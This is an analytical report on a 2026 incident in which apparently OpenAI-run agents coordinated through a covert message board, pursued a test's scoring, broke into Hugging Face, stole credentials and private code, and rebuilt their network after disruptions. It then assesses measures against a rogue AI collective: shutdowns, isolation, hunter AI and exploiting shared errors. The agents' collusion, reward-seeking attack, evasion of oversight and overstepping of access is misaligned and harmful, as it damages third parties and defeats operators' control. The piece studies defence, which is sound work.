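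The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. In some projects the successor put a long-running agent in charge, and that agent recruited others, which had little budget left, to run experiments that could ruin their own tests. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

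Other agents sent the remaining 90 percent of assignments, so agents would still have received orders without the successor. But the successor did make a difference to some projects. One effort to learn about the scoring died down after a burst of activity on July 9 and revived only when the successor assigned agents to lead it.

Early on July 11, one agent found a way to get at some of Hugging Face's data, and another confirmed it on the board. A third dropped its own project and set up a place on the board for organizing the attack. Over the day, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. New coordinators, including one called JAN183411, led the attack instead of the successor and divided up the work. The collective had changed its plan and its leaders within a day, though nobody had removed the old leaders.

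Most agents seem to have joined without needing an order. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring, while only 25 were responding at least partly to an assignment. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications. If the classifications are roughly right, the agents behaved much like officers under command by intent, except that nobody had to explain the purpose to them because they had the same kind of task.

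About 95 percent of the agents ran the same model, which probably also helped. The investigators noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. The agents seem to have had something like Boyd's shared orientation from the start.

Their similarity also led them to share a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. It apparently did not, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. The attack on Hugging Face therefore resulted from a common-mode failure, a false belief that spread through hundreds of agents and that no enemy had planted.

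### The board erased on July 6

Agents had been leaving each other messages on OpenAI's systems since May. In early July they overloaded the internal service that held the messages, and it failed late on July 4. OpenAI switched to a new copy of the service on July 6, which erased the messages. It allowed experiments to restart on July 7, and the first agents in the investigators' data began work at about 21:00 UTC that day. Some of them were communicating again by 17:00 on July 8, 20 hours later. In OpenAI's log, the first new message appears about an hour before that.

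These agents were newly launched and had not seen the erased messages, so they were forming a new collective more than restoring the old one. Some agents started a board that afternoon, and PHASEONE10841, which didn't know about it, founded a second one that became dominant. Removing the founders of either board would probably not have prevented a board from appearing.

The conditions that had produced the first board remained, since many tasks were still impossible and the rebuilt service still gave agents a way to leave messages. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels during training, and that the training had reinforced the habit. The habit was part of the model, so erasing the board didn't remove it. Unlike the bots of GameOver Zeus, every new agent started with the skills to rebuild the network.

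Coordination among AI agents can depend on small details of the setup. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one line listing a shared board was enough to start it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), removing one instruction cut coordination from 50 of 50 trials to 1 of 50 in one model.

The rebuild did delay the agents in gaining administrator access. Agents had gained it on the old service on June 26 through a weakness that OpenAI later closed. The new agents didn't gain it until July 13, more than five days after the restart. Closing the weakness probably explains more of this delay than the loss of messages does.

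The erasure is a poor test of isolation because OpenAI left a channel open. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes an attempt to curtail the agents' messaging that didn't fully succeed. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders of the response didn't realize that the board existed or how much the communication mattered. They were fixing a security weakness and erased the board as a side effect. A defender who knew about the board would have looked for other places where agents could write.

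### A shared task whose owner fell silent

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. A project could have an "owner", and other agents could post HOLD to ask for a pause or VETO to block a proposal. One team kept a file in a shared location, and only the file's owner, which the team called B, had permission to change it. The file disappeared, and B didn't answer.

Another member, D, had its own copy of the file and used the wait to test it. D hesitated to put the copy in place because the rules allowed only B to write there. It then recalled that a third agent in a similar situation had waited for a time and then acted. D followed this precedent by announcing a countdown on the board. Nobody objected, so D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and continued to monitor the project without making changes.

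This was a good way to handle a missing leader. D had a spare copy, a precedent and a working channel to announce its plan. B's reaction mattered too, because if B had insisted on its old authority as owner, two agents could have ended up changing the same file.

With a countdown, silence counts as agreement, which is reasonable only if the other agents have had time to read the message. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. An attacker who could delay messages would get the same result even with a longer countdown. D, like General A in the two generals problem, couldn't tell whether nobody objected or nobody had received the message.

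Sometimes the agents quickly recognized that a member was gone for good. One agent volunteered for an experiment that could crash it, promised to report back and didn't. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The agents were worse at predicting a series of interruptions that affected many of them at once. Several confidently announced patterns that turned out to be wrong, and at least one persuaded others to rush their work before an interruption that never came.

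These anecdotes show that some agents could replace an owner or notice a loss, but not how often they did. The investigators' AI assistants chose many of the anecdotes from an enormous record, and a successful takeover is easier to spot than a project that quietly stopped when its owner did. B was also absent only temporarily, and taking over one file is much easier than taking over a campaign involving hundreds of agents.

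### The coordinators stop on July 12

At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including JAN183411, stopped at the same time. AI analysis had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and all eleven had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing many budgets running out at once. They don't know what the process was, and they didn't examine the ends of these transcripts to confirm that the agents stopped unexpectedly.

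Activity on the board fell sharply, and the attack was already much smaller by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Losing the coordinators could explain the decline, but ordinary agents had stopped too, which would also reduce activity. Suppose 300 agents are sending 1,500 messages an hour, and 200 of them stop, including every coordinator. If the other 100 send 500 messages an hour, each is as active as before, and losing the coordinators had no visible effect on them. If they send only 200, each is much less active, and the loss of the coordinators may be the reason. Wijk and colleagues don't make this kind of comparison.

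The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the attack had produced little that helped fool the scoring system. The successor seemed to lose interest after agents it had sent to look for a useful connection found none. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Activity might have declined on July 12 even if no agent had stopped.

Message counts also understate what the remaining agents could do. OpenAI's list of key events includes 12 steps in the attack on Hugging Face on July 11 and eight on July 12, all eight after the coordinators stopped. The agents then stole more credentials and reached Hugging Face's internal network, and early on July 13 they copied private source code. They were building on access that the larger group had gained, so this doesn't show that they could have started the attack without that group. The list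 also counts very different events equally.

There is some evidence that the survivors were also still coordinating. By about 03:00 on July 13, agents had prepared an attack on OpenAI's internal service, and OpenAI reports that they held off until they received a signal from other agents. They gained administrator access later that morning. Within about a day of losing its leading coordinators, the collective was concentrating on this new target, and an agent called CDA23 had become an important coordinator of the effort and perhaps also of what remained of the Hugging Face attack.

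The board made this easier. The other agents' links to each other did not run through the coordinators, so those links survived when the coordinators stopped. The others could also still read the old messages and find out what their colleagues had been doing. July 12 is therefore a fairly narrow test of decapitation, because the collective lost its coordinators but kept its shared record, communications and motive.

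### Impersonation and signed messages

The board could not verify who had written a message, so any agent could post under any name. At around 07:00 on July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. The accident showed how easily a deliberate false order could work.

CDA23 responded within the hour by announcing that future go-ahead messages would need a digital signature and publishing a key that others could use to check its signatures. Another 18 agents published keys over the next two hours and 20 minutes. By the end of the day, the 19 agents had signed 429 messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

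The agents had been much slower to adopt personal mailboxes, an earlier improvement meant to make messages easier to find. One agent created a mailbox for itself on July 9, but nobody ever used it. Another agent apparently had the same idea independently about five hours later, and the first clear case of copying that the investigators found came roughly eight hours after that. Signing may have spread faster because the accident had just shown why it was useful, or because an important coordinator was asking for it. Either way, the collective could still adopt a new procedure after losing its earlier leaders.

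The protection was incomplete because most agents never signed anything, and at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature proved only that a message came from whoever had published the key. The agents had no independent list of members, so an intruder could have joined under a new name and published its own key. The defenders who took down Sality exploited a similar weakness.

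Nobody deliberately tested these defenses during the investigation period. The incident is good evidence that agents can recognize impersonation as a problem and start to fix it, but it provides almost no evidence of how well they would resist an opponent sending plausible false orders.

### What the shutdown removed

The board continued to influence agents after many of its authors had stopped. After July 13, a later group rediscovered it and began signing messages as the earlier agents had. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that the earlier ones had left in the internal service and used it to regain administrator access, continuing part of the original coordinators' work without having met them.

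An alert that day led OpenAI to act against the agents deliberately. Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, blocked new ones and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all use of the model that had driven the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | Agents | Shared record | Way to communicate | What followed |
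|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | New ones launched the next day | Erased | One remained | New board within 20 hours of the restart |
| July 12 | Many stopped, including the leading coordinators | Kept | Kept | Less activity, but a new coordinator by the next day |
| July 19–20 | Runs stopped and new ones blocked | Disabled | Blocked | OpenAI then shut down the main model |

Each of the earlier disruptions left the agents something they could use to reorganize. The shutdown removed the agents, their messages and their means of communicating, and kept anyone from launching more on the same test. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers and the model. By July 23 it had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 it found and stopped one more version that had been running with little traffic.

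## Whether a hostile AI collective could be broken up

Defenders would have a much harder time than OpenAI did in July 2026 if a hostile collective's agents ran in many countries, on computers that no single company or government controlled. Nobody has yet fought such a collective, so most of the evidence comes from arguments, exercises and laboratory tests.

### Five places where coherence could reside

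Something has to keep the agents' actions fitting together, and defenders can look for it in five places.

| Source of coherence | What attacks it | How the collective could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | Decapitation | Another agent takes over the job |
| Links between agents | Isolation | Agents use another route or wait for service to return |
| Shared records | Destruction or corruption | Agents pool their own copies or start again |
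| Goals common to all copies | Withdrawing the model or deceiving the agents | New copies of the model have the same goals |
| Computers and power | Switching off, seizing or destroying them | Surviving agents start copies on other computers |

Stopping the coordinators probably harms the collective least in the long run, because any equally capable agent can replace them once it knows what the others are working on. It can learn that from a shared record, which makes the record a better target. Agents that kept their own copies can rebuild the record, but if the copies differ, they have to agree on which is right.

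Goals shared by all copies of a model are the hardest to attack. An officer has to be told the commander's intent, but an AI agent and its replacement can both get their goals from training, so cutting the links between agents doesn't remove those goals. Defenders can withdraw the model only if they control every copy. Otherwise, they would have to deceive the agents about which actions serve their goals. As with the cut-off battalions, though, shared goals don't determine which agent does which task.

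Everything else depends on computers and power. Soldiers can fight on after losing their headquarters, but an AI agent stops running when its computer shuts down. Switching off computers is therefore closer to destroying an army than to paralyzing it, and it works however the collective organizes itself.

### What the case for disruption assumes

The argument for breaking up a collective, instead of hunting down every member, needs four things to be true:

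1. Defenders can find the source of its coherence.
2. They can disable it faster than the collective can restore it.
3. They can do this at a bearable cost.
4. The separated agents are less dangerous than the collective was.

All four probably hold for agents inside one company's data center, but become more doubtful as the agents spread. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short window after a capable AI begins operating independently, when it still depends on computers that authorities can identify. Defenders who act during that window can use much cheaper measures.

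### Finding the agents

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a good case in which a rogue AI has spread only to a few data centers that are easy to locate, and shutting those down is technically fairly simple. In the bad case, many copies run on personal computers. Tracking them all down could be effectively impossible, and the researchers aren't sure that anyone could shut such a system down. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. This gives them a reason to stress how hard a late response would be, but the distinction between the two cases doesn't depend on the institute's view.

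Defenders might not know at first that they were fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organization RAND explored this problem in four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty people took part, including 17 current or former American officials. Each group played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

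In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

The participants found that the right response depended on who had launched the attack, and that the possible responses conflicted. If it was China, they wanted to mobilize against it. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, which would be hard to get while mobilizing against it. They looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

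They also doubted that the United States could widely shut down the affected machines. They preferred to shut down only the most dangerous ones, but did not know which those were or how to coordinate with the companies that built and ran them. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

The scenario assumed that the agents had already spread, so the exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is. Nobody tested whether any of the proposed shutdowns would work, either. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis. In all four runs, the participants wanted a targeted shutdown capability that they thought the government did not have.

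### Removing agents faster than they multiply

Even if defenders can find many of the agents, the rest may replace them. In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes argued that authorities would find it very hard to shut down rogue agents scattered across many sites, but disagreed about whether such a population would plausibly become large.

Its growth rate matters a great deal. Suppose a collective has 1,000 agents and grows by 20 percent a month. After a month it has 1,200, and defenders have to remove 200 of them, or 16.7 percent, to get back to 1,000. If they remove only 15 percent each month, the collective still grows by 2 percent a month. With g as the monthly growth rate, the share they have to exceed is:

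share removed each month = g ÷ (1 + g)

| Growth per month | Removal needed to stop growth | Time to recover from a single removal of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% a month | About 13 months |
| 50% | 33.3% a month | About 6 months |
| 100% | 50% a month | A little over 3 months |

This assumes that the agents never run short of computers to move to, so the recovery times are too short. But the table shows why one large raid may achieve less than a smaller, continuous effort. Police had a similar problem with botnets when the operators could rebuild them.

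Breaking coordination may slow a collective's growth, even though it doesn't remove any agents. Suppose agents need one another's help to obtain computers, and isolating them cuts growth from 20 percent a month to 5 percent. Defenders who remove 10 percent of the agents each month would then shrink the collective by 5.5 percent a month. Without the isolation, it would grow by 8 percent a month despite the removals. If each agent can copy itself without help, isolating agents wouldn't slow growth, but cutting off their access to new computers would.

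Recent models can apparently do much of this alone. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which AI models broke into vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves. The success rate rose from 6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6 within a year. A smaller model, working from a single prompt, spread through a chain of four machines on three continents. These rates were measured on vulnerable servers, so they don't show how fast agents would spread against real defenses. But they are a reason to doubt that copying will remain the hard part.

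Defenders can also try to reduce the growth rate directly. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud computing companies, financial services and online job sites, which a rogue AI might use to get resources. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly considers how to manage the threat from outside the model, through where people deploy an AI, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. These measures would have to be in place before the agents spread.

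Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat for good. If authorities restore the networks or the power after containment alone, the surviving agents can start again, and the danger returns to roughly its earlier level. He thinks the surest remedy would be to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage was already enormous.

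### Vermeer's three options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines extreme measures against a rogue AI. It assumes that the AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. It considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. This excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which Vermeer thinks would probably be an important part of any response.

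**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploding in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then the effect is uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection.

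The attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight back, but it might do the opposite by wrecking the power grid. Other nuclear powers would have to understand that the explosions were not the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer doubts that all these conditions could hold at once. If defenders knew where their targets were, they could use something less destructive.

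**A global internet shutdown.** This is isolation on the largest possible scale, and the internet resists it for much the same reason that Baran's mesh did. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to route traffic. The United States would need control of nearly all of them at the same time, and most are probably abroad.
- The operators of the internet's central address book, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could shut it down. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this looks more practical. But other computers keep copies of the entries, which would last about a day, and an AI may not need the names at all, since they exist mainly for people's convenience.
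- Workers could physically disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry traffic between networks. There are over 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables, so Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection is impossible. Disabling the busiest ones would slow communication without ending it.

Slowing the agents' communication could still be useful if they needed to move large amounts of data, for example to copy themselves, but it would do less to stop a short message such as a change of plan. Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it.

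**Specialized AI.** Defenders could release what Vermeer calls "digital vermin", programs that spread from computer to computer and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They could also build what he calls hunter/killer AI to find and remove the rogue agents. Specialized AI is the only one of his options aimed at the agents themselves, and he thinks it is relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative.

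Keeping control of the hunter is difficult. If people restrict it too tightly, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but loosening the restrictions may create a second rogue AI. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* raises the same worry about a whole war. People who insist on AIs that only follow simple instructions might lose, but handing the war to AIs acting at superhuman speed would mean giving up a great deal of power. Defenders would have one advantage because they could run their AI openly in whole data centers while the rogue agents looked for computers to take over.

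Some of these options would also interfere with each other. A specialized hunter AI needs working networks to reach its targets, so an internet shutdown would trap it along with them. Vermeer's suggested order avoids part of this problem by releasing the hunter AI first, shutting down the internet next and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would use such AI mainly after containment, because it can't cut off power or computers at once. The AI would then have to work through whatever networks the defenders had left running.

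### The defenders need the same networks

An army that jams an enemy's radios can usually keep its own working, but defenders who shut down the internet would cut themselves off too, because hospitals, banks, food suppliers and the authorities running the response all depend on it. They would then have to organize the removal of the remaining agents without it.

Participants in one of RAND's exercises pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The networks might therefore be unreliable even if nobody shut them down, and an official might not know whether an order to disconnect a power station was real. Participants wanted secure communications prepared in advance. Participants in all four runs also wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

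If defenders in several countries had to use failing communication links to agree on a simultaneous shutdown, they would face a version of the two generals' problem. They could avoid it by settling the time and procedure beforehand. For the most extreme cases, Gruetzemacher suggests rules under which operators of critical infrastructure would shut it down if they could not reach anyone in authority. This is pre-delegation triggered by silence, so a rogue AI or an ordinary fault could set off the shutdown by cutting communications. Gruetzemacher recognizes the danger of false alarms and would generally reserve automatic triggers for smaller measures that operators can quickly reverse, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast.

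A widespread shutdown of power and production could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, which also affects whether leaders would order one. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an incident that threatened comparable harm, and he argues that stockpiles and backups make the decision more credible by making a shutdown more survivable. These preparations are probably the most useful part of his proposal, because they would help after an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack even if no rogue AI ever appeared.

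Defenders may also depend on AI. In every run of RAND's exercise, at least some participants expected to need AI to defend against the attacks and wanted plans for developing it during the crisis. Shutting down data centers to stop the rogue agents could stop that work too.

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher broadly agree about these dangers, but their views are not independent. Vermeer co-wrote the report on the exercises, Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, and Gruetzemacher's framework draws on Vermeer's work.

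### Whether separated agents are less dangerous

Cutting the links between the agents would help defenders most if the attack required many agents to act together, as one on power stations across a continent might. It would help much less against an agent that can do serious damage alone. Hezbollah in 2024 and Iran in 2026 kept firing after attacks on their command, but neither managed the massed fire that its opponents feared most.

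As with the river crossing, isolating the agents does more harm before they have agreed on a plan, or after something has made the plan obsolete.

Isolated agents would also be harder to negotiate with. RAND's participants wanted to understand the rogue AI's motives so they could communicate with it. An agreement with a coordinator might restrain the whole collective while its links worked, but once those links were cut, each agent would have to hear of the agreement and believe it. Defenders who may want a ceasefire therefore have a reason to leave at least one trustworthy channel open, even though the agents could use it to coordinate.

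Separating the members of a collective that is still growing is at best a temporary success. If one copy survived and the population doubled every month, there would be more than 1,000 copies after ten months.

### Interchangeable copies and shared weaknesses

A collective of identical copies is very resistant to the loss of individual members because any copy can replace any other. Someone trying to switch off 10,000 copies in different buildings still has 10,000 separate targets. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a deception that works on one may work on nearly all of them.

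There is a standard formula for how little extra judgment the copies provide. If N agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ, combining their answers is only as good as combining those of a smaller number of fully independent agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives that number as:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on questions that called for rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent agents. When five copies debated, their disagreement fell by 93 percent, but they improved on a single agent by only about 2 percent. Agreement among the copies was therefore very weak evidence that they were right.

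A mixture of models would be harder to fool, but perhaps less so than one would hope. The correlation between different models in the same tests was 0.591, so by the formula 30 of them would be worth about 1.7 independent agents. These were small models answering one kind of question, and the figures may not apply to stronger agents on long projects. Agents that can test their ideas against the world should also correct some of their shared mistakes.

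Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions and measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, after allowing for chance. This shared failure was about 48 percent lower among the pairs whose writing differed most in structure than among the most similar pairs, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Training can also make models more alike. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that an attacker generally needed fewer distinct attacks to compromise a whole group of models after they had learned from the same teacher model.

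*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single input could make all the agents built on one model fail at once. Defenders facing a hostile collective could exploit this weakness, but they would first have to find an input or a false belief that made the agents harmless. A shared mistake can also make a collective more dangerous, as it did with the July 2026 agents, whose mistake led them to attack Hugging Face.

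Isolation and deception could work better together. While the links work, an agent that recognizes a decoy can warn all the others, but isolated agents each have to recognize it alone. The defenders would have to place the decoy where every isolated agent would come across it, which again requires knowing where the agents are.

The defenders' AI could share the rogue agents' weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes software, defends it and tests it, the model tends to miss the same flaws in each role. It cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been statistically independent. A hunter built on the rogue agents' model might predict their behavior well but overlook whatever they overlook, and a trick that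 fooled them could fool it too. Defenders would probably do better with several hunters built on different models, even if some were less capable.
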